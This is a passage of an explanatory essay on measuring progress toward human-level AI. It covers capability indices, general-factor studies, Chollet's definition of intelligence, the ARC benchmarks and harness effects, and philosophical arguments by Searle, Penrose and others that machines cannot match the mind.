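score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D, and about 88 percent when α × (C − D) equals 2. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests. This helps because developers abandon tests once nearly every model does well on them.

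Epoch scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (December 2024) at 142.3, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. Scores rose about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and about 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra.

Only the differences between these scores are meaningful. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the index has no natural zero, and Astra's score being a third higher than GPT-4's doesn't mean that Astra is a third more intelligent. The index's units come from fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the best model's score rises by 14 to 16 points a year, it would be about 215 at the end of 2029. But the index doesn't rate people, so that score would not show whether Kurzweil's forecast had come true.

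*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that the single number predicts test scores well, but also that one model can be better at coding and another at understanding images. It cites an analysis, based on much the same data, that found a further dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with poor vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models often have this profile.

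### A general factor in machines

Other researchers have looked for a general factor directly, treating models as the test-takers. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found one that accounted for 66 percent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many* (2026) gives 79.4 percent for leading models.

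These results fit poorly with Kelly's expectation that machine minds would differ in many directions. MIRI, in its reply to Davis, also saw no obvious reason to expect a number as informative as *g* for machines. But the figures probably exaggerate how unified the models are. Later models tend to beat earlier ones at everything, which would produce correlations even if the abilities were unconnected. Developers also train models on overlapping text and aim for high scores on the same tests. Ilić and Gignac thought their tests were too similar and declined to call the factor general intelligence. They would expect general intelligence to show up in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

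The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that on four benchmarks it explained 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The later group contained only four models, too few to confirm a decline, and the 79.4 percent reported in *One Capability or Many* is little evidence of one.

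All these studies compare models with one another. A strong factor among models means that a model that is better at one thing is usually better at most others, which makes it more likely that one will eventually beat people at everything. But a model that is as good as a person at mathematics may still be worse than a person at remembering last week's conversation.

### Ten scores instead of one

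In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They compared models with people by scoring the models out of 10 in each of ten broad areas from a standard psychological theory of human abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed.

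GPT-4 scored 27 points out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but only 4 for vision and none for storing long-term memories. Later models have made these totals out of date, but the scores still show that a total can hide large gaps in ability. The researchers warn that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that human abilities are too specialised to define generality. That is a fair complaint about the name, but human abilities are the right comparison for a forecast of human-level AI, and ten scores are much more informative than one.

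### Four abilities, five dates

The date when a machine reaches human level depends a lot on how its test scores are combined. Suppose humans score 100 on each of four tests, and a machine gains a fixed number of points on each test every year.

| Ability | Year the machine reaches 100 | Points gained per year | Score in autumn 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2025 | 20 | 175 |
| Programming | 2027 | 10 | 118 |
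| Social understanding | 2033 | 5 | 79 |
| Manual skill | 2043 | 5 | 29 |

A forecaster who counts the first ability to reach 100 would say human-level AI arrived in 2025. One who waits for the machine's average score to reach 100 would say autumn 2028, because its surplus in mathematics offsets its clumsiness. The average of the four years is 2032. A forecaster who requires most of the abilities would say 2033, and one who requires all four would say 2043. OpenAI uses the "most" standard when it refers to "most economically valuable work".

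Hendrycks and colleagues' total works like the last of these, because no area can earn more than 10 points, so a surplus in one cannot offset a deficit in another. Goldfeder and colleagues are similarly strict, since they want machines that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do.

The strictest date, which requires machines to match people in every ability, is also the least stable. Adding a fifth ability that machines will not match until 2060 would move it from 2043 to 2060, while the date for the first ability would stay at 2025. By 2043 the machine would score 460 in mathematics, so it would never have resembled an ordinary person.

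On Chalmers's argument, a runaway could begin as soon as machines were good enough at whatever improves AI. If programming alone were enough, the runaway could start around 2027 in this example, sixteen years before the machine matched people at everything. If improving AI also required manual skill, such as the skill to build chip factories, machines could not sustain the runaway without human help until 2043.

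## Tests that would show a machine has matched the mind

All the dates in that example are based on test scores, on the assumption that a machine with a human score has the ability behind it. François Chollet rejects this assumption. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn. A machine can reach the same skill without that ability, so its skill isn't evidence of it. A forecaster who extends a chart of test scores up to the human level may be predicting something other than human-level intelligence.

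### How to buy a score

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes two ways to "buy" skill. One is to build in knowledge of the task, as the programmers of a chess machine do, and the other is to supply unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win. The program could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

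In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell noted that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and hoped that work on it would lead to a general account of thought. Chollet replies that people use those abilities to play chess. But Deep Blue won without most of them, and its builders learned little that applied beyond similar board games. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks.

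He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little experience and built-in knowledge a system needs to master new tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes:

skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full formula averages this over a chosen range of tasks, gives more weight to the tasks people value, and allows for the different courses of practice a system might go through. It measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

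- Prior knowledge is the share of that program's information that the system has before it starts.
- Experience is the relevant information that practice offers and the system has not yet absorbed, added up over every round.
- Generalization difficulty is the share still missing if one has both the system's starting state and the shortest program that gets all the practice examples right. It is zero when the test demands nothing beyond the practice.

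Suppose two systems get the same score on a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.4. Both start with a tenth of what they need, which counts as prior knowledge of 0.1. Each round of practice offers 0.05 of relevant information that the learner has not yet absorbed. One system needs 10 rounds and the other needs 100, because it has to see the same things repeatedly, so their experience totals 0.5 and 5. At equal skill, Chollet's measure gives the fast learner 0.4/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and the slow one 0.4/(0.1 + 5), or 0.08. An ordinary test would give them the same score, but by this measure the fast learner is more than eight times as intelligent at the task.

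Building in the answer does not help either. If a third system starts with nine-tenths of the solution, its generalization difficulty can be at most 0.1. Even with no practice, its score can be no higher than 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

As with Legg and Hutter's formula, nobody can compute these values exactly. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea reduces to it. The doubt is reasonable, since a surgeon of sixty may learn more slowly than she did at twenty and still be a better surgeon now, and her patients care about her skill. Similarly, a machine whose skills came from heavy training or built-in knowledge could transform an economy. Chollet's definition matters most for predicting what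 a machine will do in situations its builders did not prepare it for.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet put his ideas into practice with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles. Each shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. The solver then sees a new first grid and has to draw the second, getting its size and the colour of every cell right.

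The puzzles contain no language. They assume only knowledge that Chollet believes people have from birth, for example that objects hold together, that small numbers can be compared and that one thing can be inside another. Every puzzle has its own rule, and he kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

In 2019, no machine-learning method seemed able to tackle ARC. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by brute-force search, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In 2024 the foundation, which Chollet co-founded, offered $600,000 for a score of 85 percent, and nobody won it. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) called this "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Shortly after the contest, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, scored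 76 percent at a low-effort setting and 88 percent at a high-effort one.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that these advances created a need for a harder version. People take about five minutes on a puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, compared with thirty seconds in the original. Models started near zero again, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) records rapid gains. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent at $2.20 a puzzle, and a system that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its solutions scored 54 percent at $30 a puzzle.

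| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | contest winner | about 20 percent |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, high effort | 88 percent |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | best model | 3.0 percent |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | best model | above 90 percent |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 percent, as rescored in April |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7 percent |
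| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own memory features | 99.9 percent |

The foundation suspects that some of the progress on the first two versions came from training on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended this. A company can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, yet it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. This shows that the model had seen a good deal of ARC material, but not that it had trained on millions of similar puzzles.

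### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes, so it measures experience much more directly than the earlier versions. To score each level, the number of actions people need is divided by the number the machine needs, and the result is squared. If people need 10 actions, a machine that needs 100 gets 1 percent, and one that needs 20 gets 25 percent.

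The foundation says humans can solve 100 percent of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that an ordinary person finishes them all. The human action count also comes only from people who completed the level, so the standard is a successful player rather than an average one.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for Astra because the testers ran it in two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model each new screen, passes its moves to the game and controls what it keeps from earlier turns. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write. In the other, the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and OpenAI's software condensed long histories to make them fit.

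Memory seems to account for most of the gap. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best score in the standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

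The right figure for comparing companies is 62.7 percent. News reports that compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent used scores from different tests. When comparing Astra with people, 99.9 percent may be fairer, because the human players remembered what they had just done. The adapter also gives no hints about the games, unlike a harness from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and left it at 0 on another. The foundation still believes that a truly general machine should manage with the standard harness.

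In the adapter, at its highest effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

But counting actions measures only one of the two quantities in the denominator of Chollet's formula, experience within the game. It leaves out what Astra brought to the game. The foundation made the hidden games different from the public ones to limit this advantage, and people also arrive with years of experience, often including video games. Outsiders still can't tell how much of each solution came from Astra's earlier training. Astra learned the games with less practice than people needed, which is remarkable, but nobody has shown that it would rank above them on the full formula.

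### Right answers from the wrong rule

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has a different worry about scores. In "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" (2021), she traced overconfident forecasts to four fallacies:

- People assume that progress on narrow tasks is progress towards general intelligence, which is Dreyfus's first-step fallacy.
- They forget Moravec's paradox and expect machines to find the same things easy or hard as people do.
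- They describe programs and tests with words for human abilities, such as "understand" or "learn", and then take the words literally.
- They assume that intelligence is all in the brain and does not depend on the body.

The third fallacy, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott had called "wishful mnemonics", is the most relevant to testing. If researchers call a test "reading comprehension" and a machine beats people at it, newspapers report that machines now read better than people, even though the machine may only have found patterns in that set of questions. The foundation encourages the same mistake by putting "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, in the name of its puzzles.

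Mitchell and her colleagues have looked for such patterns using ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) found that people did much better than machines, and *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) found that GPT-4 was still far behind people.

Two years later, the scores no longer separated machines from people. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 test grids in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a study Mitchell co-wrote. With the grids written as numbers, o3 got 77 percent right at medium effort, while people who saw them as pictures got 73 percent. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer and judged whether it was the one the puzzle's designer intended.

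In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary, and it produced a wrong answer on the new grid. In a version of the test where the models could run code, about 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or mistaken rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's correct answers.

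The difference is probably real, but less certain than those two numbers make it look. The researchers could not classify the rules for about 19 percent of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or mistaken, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. Nobody has tested whether people who saw numbers instead of pictures would use the same shortcuts. All three models are also well out of date.

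Scores can also understate a machine's grasp of a puzzle, because it may work out the rule but still draw the wrong grid. When o3 was shown the puzzles as pictures, it stated the intended rule 40 percent of the time but produced the right grid only 29 percent of the time.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. A model that has understood a puzzle's rule should apply it correctly every time. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten right in only 23 percent. It solved 63 percent of all grids, so if its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all ten right in only about 1 percent of puzzles. This suggests that it had mastered some rules and only partly grasped others. The study tested models that anyone can download, so the result may not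 hold for the leading commercial ones.

The same study shows how extra training examples can raise a score. A small network trained only on these puzzles, with three examples of each, got all ten grids right in 2 percent of the puzzles. After the researchers retrained it with 24 examples of each, that rose to 58 percent, far more than any of the large models. Anyone who saw only the final scores would rank this network first without knowing that it had needed eight times as many examples.

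### The charge of moving the goalposts

People who defend AI forecasts have long complained that, as the writer Pamela McCorduck observed, whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, critics said it wasn't thinking. Chollet answers that the critics were right about the programs but had chosen the wrong tests. In his view, the intelligence in a chess program belonged to the researchers who worked out how to build it. This is a fair answer about chess, but if critics could keep using it, they could excuse any number of failed tests.

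In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that critics have for too long revised their hypotheses after every machine success, which they compare to dogma. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" artificial systems are already generally intelligent. In an article for the University of California, Johnson describes their three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few humans achieve it. Chen and colleagues think the leading language models have reached the first two.

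In a published reply, one critic objects to treating humans and language models as two black boxes to compare by their outputs. The critic considers this a false symmetry because people formed the idea of intelligence by studying human minds, whereas engineers designed language models and know the principles on which they work. But knowing how a machine was trained does not tell us everything it can do, and it would be odd if people became less intelligent once scientists understood the brain.

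*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects more to the question than to the answer, and notes that the comment it discusses switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The switch matters because many people use the second term for a machine that can do nearly all human work, which requires much more than showing intelligence across many subjects.

Chollet's argument raises a harder problem for Chen and colleagues, who say we should judge machines by the evidence we accept for people. A gold medal is good evidence of a person's general intelligence because we know roughly how much practice a teenager can fit in, but a model may have trained on more problems than any teenager could read. Skill across many subjects is better evidence than any single medal, because training a model in every subject separately is expensive. But companies now spend enormous sums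 on training in many subjects at once, so even broad skill could come from training rather than general intelligence.

### Tests accepted in advance

Under a fair rule, a test would count against a view only if the people who hold the view had accepted the test beforehand. This would stop critics from rejecting a test after a machine passes it and enthusiasts from choosing one that machines have already passed. The first two levels in the *Nature* comment therefore count for little against a sceptic who never agreed to them. Chollet, for example, dismissed the Turing test in 2019 because it leaves the question to unreliable human judges, so the fact that models have since passed versions of it does not refute his view.

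The rule also limits critics, because someone who accepts no test can never be refuted but also cannot use the machines' failures as evidence.

Chollet committed himself in 2019, when he wrote that a human-level ARC solver would make it possible to program a machine, from a few demonstrations, to do a wide range of tasks that normally require humanlike intelligence. He called this highly speculative and said it might be wrong, especially if an unintelligent program could exploit weaknesses in ARC. He called o3's 2024 result a genuine breakthrough, so he did not disown the test.

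That result counts against two of his expectations. He had thought that a solver would probably search for programs in a special language with humans' basic knowledge built in by hand, but o3 came from training a language model. He had also predicted that a machine that reached a human score would have wide-ranging ability, but models that could solve the puzzles still failed at the games of ARC-AGI-3. His claim that larger models alone would not be enough has held up. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that do not reason before answering still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026.

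ARC-AGI-3 is a cleaner case, because the foundation published the passing condition in advance. A machine had to match or exceed human efficiency, averaged over all the private games, which it would be seeing for the first time. On a strict reading, Astra has not quite done this, because it played the 55 games that the foundation uses to test commercial models, not the 55 it guards more closely, and the original rules for the official leaderboard excluded harnesses. But the foundation says Astra "clears this bar", and its president, Greg Kamradt, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

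This is strong evidence against the view that machines cannot work out unfamiliar rules and goals as efficiently as people can. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed exploration, planning, memory and the ability to acquire goals among the new capabilities the games would require. Anyone who cited the March scores of below 1 percent as proof that models lacked these capabilities should accept that Astra has them, at least in games of this kind.

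It is weaker evidence that Astra is generally intelligent. ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not prove this, and the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Yet the foundation also said in its paper that it wanted the leaderboard to help the public judge how close models are to human-level general intelligence. If a score of 0.50 percent showed that models were far from it, the September scores must show that at least one model is closer.

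Machines have also reached high scores faster on each of Chollet's tests, taking five years on the first, about sixteen months on the second and less than six months on the third. Some of the speed may come from training aimed at this type of puzzle, and three tests are too few to establish a trend. But Chollet designed his tests to resist the shortcuts that had made earlier successes misleading, so a forecaster who expects human-level AI soon can now cite results on a critic's own tests as well as charts of computing power. Nobody has yet published a comparable study of the rules that the leading models of late 2026 use, so whether they meet Mitchell's standard is still unknown.

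## Arguments that no computer can match the mind

Experiments can settle Mitchell's question of whether a machine reached its answer by the intended rule. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether a machine that answers everything correctly understands any of it, and he thought correct answers could never show that it does. Roger Penrose and several later critics have argued from mathematics. Some critics deny that machines will ever behave as intelligently as people. Others deny only that such a machine would have a mind, and a singularity forecast could be right even if they are correct.

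### The Chinese room

In 1980 Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a computer program written out as instructions. People pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows the instructions to match and copy symbols, and produces answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

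Searle applied the argument to Kurzweil in 1999, when he reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. In Searle's new version, the man in the room doesn't know chess, and the symbols stand for positions on a board. With a good enough rule book, he wins without knowing that he is playing. Searle concluded that only Kasparov had played chess in his 1997 match against Deep Blue.

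Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation with the real thing. A perfect computer simulation of a stomach won't digest a pizza, and he saw no more reason to think a simulated brain would be conscious. He also distinguished two senses of "intelligence". In the psychological sense, a person is more intelligent than a dog because of the mental processes she has, and a pocket calculator has no intelligence at all. In the second sense, the calculator is more intelligent at arithmetic than she is because it gets better results. Searle accepted the second use as long as people didn't confuse it with the first.

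A forecast of what machines will do doesn't require them to understand anything. Searle even assumed, for the sake of argument, that computers "both can and will do everything [Kurzweil] says they can and will do". His argument, even if sound, therefore gives no reason to change Kurzweil's dates for machine performance. A machine that understood nothing could still design a better machine, so Vinge conceded too much when he expected hardware progress to stall if Searle was right.

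Searle's argument is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's prediction that people will move their minds into computers. If Searle is right, the copy might talk and act like the original without experiencing anything. People would then have a strong reason to refuse the procedure, though the technology would not arrive any later.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered in a letter The New York Review of Books printed that May. He argued that the man in the room is only the central processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. Kurzweil compared this to his own brain, in which no single neuron understands English although he does. Searle replied that the man doesn't understand because he has no way to get from the symbols to their meaning, and that the whole system has no way either.

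Kurzweil is right that a part can lack what the whole has, so the man in Searle's Chinese room could fail to understand Chinese even if the whole system understood it. But this doesn't show that the system does understand, and Searle could fairly ask where its understanding would come from.

Kurzweil also thought a test could detect understanding, because a competent questioner would quickly expose a machine that didn't understand language. Searle disagreed, because he thought that once we know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour is no evidence of consciousness. The two men could therefore have watched GPT-5 pass a fifteen-minute Turing test and drawn opposite conclusions.

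Kurzweil replied to the charge about simulation that he meant a "functionally equivalent" re-creation of the brain. He argued that a well-designed artificial stomach would actually digest the pizza. Searle thought the phrase obscured the problem, because a calculator is equivalent to a person in the answers it gives but doesn't have the thoughts that go with them.

Searle held that anything conscious must share the brain's power to cause consciousness, whatever it is made of. In an earlier letter to The New York Review of Books, about a review of Penrose, he denied believing that being made of transistors would prevent a computer from being conscious. So even on consciousness, he ruled out only machines that rely on a program alone.

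### Bishop's stronger conclusion

Bishop draws on Searle and Penrose to argue that the singularity will never happen. He thinks computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight, so a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone. But that conclusion is about performance, and a lack of consciousness or understanding doesn't support it.

Bishop argues that no program produces conscious experience. A program running on a fixed input goes through a fixed series of states. A cup of tea also goes through a series of physical states, and one can pair each of them with a state of the program. If the program's series were enough to produce experience, the tea would have experiences too, which Bishop finds absurd. Chalmers has objected that a computer would have responded differently to a different input, while the pairing does not establish what the tea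 would have done. Even if Bishop is right, a machine without experiences might still outperform people.

Bishop's argument about understanding extends the Chinese room to neural networks. He cites an experiment in which changes too small for people to see made a network misclassify pictures. This is good evidence that the network did not recognise pictures as people do, but it gives little support to Searle's conclusion, which would apply equally to a network that never made a mistake. Only Bishop's third reason, which he takes from Penrose, would limit what a computer can do.

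### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, made his case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), developing an argument that the philosopher John Lucas had published in 1961. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer can apply mechanically to prove theorems. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In outline, the argument runs:

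1. Suppose some program captures everything a mathematician can establish with certainty. The program then amounts to a formal system, F.
2. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system that includes basic arithmetic, a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G".
3. If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G, and so G is true.
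4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
5. She can therefore establish something that F can't, which contradicts the first step. No program captures what she can do.

The standard reply is that she has established only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to contain everything she could ever prove, and she may have no way to check such a system for contradictions. Mathematicians have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in the axioms from which Gottlob Frege had spent years deriving arithmetic.

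People may also have Gödel sentences. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered one for Lucas, in effect "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it. We would not usually call that a serious limit on his intelligence.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that people cope with holding inconsistent beliefs. In standard logic, a single contradiction allows a system to prove anything, but someone with two conflicting beliefs doesn't start believing everything. Armstrong and colleagues think Lucas assumed that a real program would behave more like a perfect formal system than like a person. Language models are a reason to doubt this assumption, because the arithmetic inside them follows exact rules, yet the statements they produce can be mistaken and contradict one another, as ours can.

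In 1994, Penrose offered a subtler version of the argument. He claimed that mathematicians who trust their own reasoning and suppose that they are the formal system F will reach a contradiction. Chalmers replied in 1995 that complete trust in one's own reasoning produces the contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a computer.

Unlike Searle, Penrose claims that people can do something computers cannot. But it is hard to name a useful task that computers would therefore be unable to do. Armstrong and colleagues find no limit on performance in Lucas's version of the argument, and derive from it only a prediction that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. The proofs that machines produced in 2026 do not refute Penrose, who never denied that a computer can find proofs within a fixed system. But nearly all published mathematics fits within such systems, so a machine confined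 to one could still do most of a mathematician's research. Penrose's argument also applies only to computers. If he is right that the brain uses physics no computer can reproduce, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same physics.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that machines will ever be as capable as people. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) sets out the first edition's argument. They argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. The brain is a complex system, and they say mathematics cannot supply such a model for a complex system. They conclude that human-level AI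 is impossible, and therefore so is the singularity.

They define a complex system as one whose future depends on a long history and whose past averages are a poor guide to what comes next. They add that the errors of any approximate model will grow exponentially. For example, an error of 0.1 percent that doubles every day passes 100 percent on the tenth day.

A computer model may not have to match a particular brain exactly to produce a mind. After a few weeks, a weather model no longer matches the actual weather, but it still produces realistic rain and wind. A model of a mind likewise needs to be realistic, but it doesn't have to predict what a particular person will say on a given day. Rapaport makes a related point by asking whose brain the model is supposed to match. A machine only has to fall somewhere within the range of human intelligence, and it may reach that range without copying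 a brain at all.

Rapaport's other main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith do not justify the word "cannot". They claim a mathematical impossibility like that of the halting problem, but offer no proof comparable to Turing's, which showed that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They show that known methods fail, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as ruling out the revolution in mathematics that a better method would require. Before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, one could have argued in the same way that nobody would ever understand motion. A textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite calls such systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

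They also demand more of machines than of people. They argue that driverless cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers don't have that reliability, and Waymo's taxis carry passengers without it. People deal with a complicated world using incomplete models, and Rapaport suggests that a mind that tried to represent everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

Their claim about training data is easier to check. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation, because no fixed set of examples represents how people talk. Developers have since trained language models on text from the web, without a mathematical model of the brain, and people often mistake these models for humans. A defender can still say that the models fail in some conversations and so don't meet the strict standard of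 "any conversation," but people fail in some conversations too.

### A theorem about learning from people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept, unlike Landgrebe and Smith, that thinking is a form of computation and that some program could behave like a person. But they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

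They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw perfect examples of situations and of what people do in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her program A must fit within a given amount of memory, and must satisfy:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here, s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in s. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. On the right, |B_s|/|B| is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If half the possible behaviours are human-like, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n, a program that does something human-like 51 percent of the time is good enough. The learning method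 doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies data and promises that either a small, fast program predicts it perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on this data several times and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If any program beat chance, the first case would hold, and if none did, the second would probably hold. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so her fast method can't exist.

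"Intractable" means that the work grows too quickly as the problem gets larger. Suppose a method takes 2ⁿ steps on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second. It finishes in about a millisecond when n = 50 but takes about 40,000 years when n = 100. Strictly, the proof shows that the problem is "NP-hard". Most computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no fast method exists for such problems.

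Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys" that behave wrongly in exponentially many situations. Unlike Searle's claim, theirs is about behaviour, so it would undermine the forecasts if true. But their theorem describes how the work grows with the size of the input and gives no figure for the situations people face, so the "few decades" do not follow from it.

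### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof is about the wrong data. In the informal description, Dr. Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour, but in the proof they can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists already knew in broad terms. It doesn't rule out a fast method that can learn from human behaviour.

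He supports this by replacing human-like behaviour with image recognition, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. The same reasoning would then imply that it is intractable to learn to recognise the ImageNet pictures, which Krizhevsky's network did in 2012, or even to learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases that matter. Guerzhoy gives the example of assigning true or false to variables so that every condition in a list holds. No known method is fast on all such lists, but a computer can solve them quickly if each condition involves only two variables. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure (chess players follow the rules of chess, for instance), so a learning method suited to that structure can succeed where a blind search fails.

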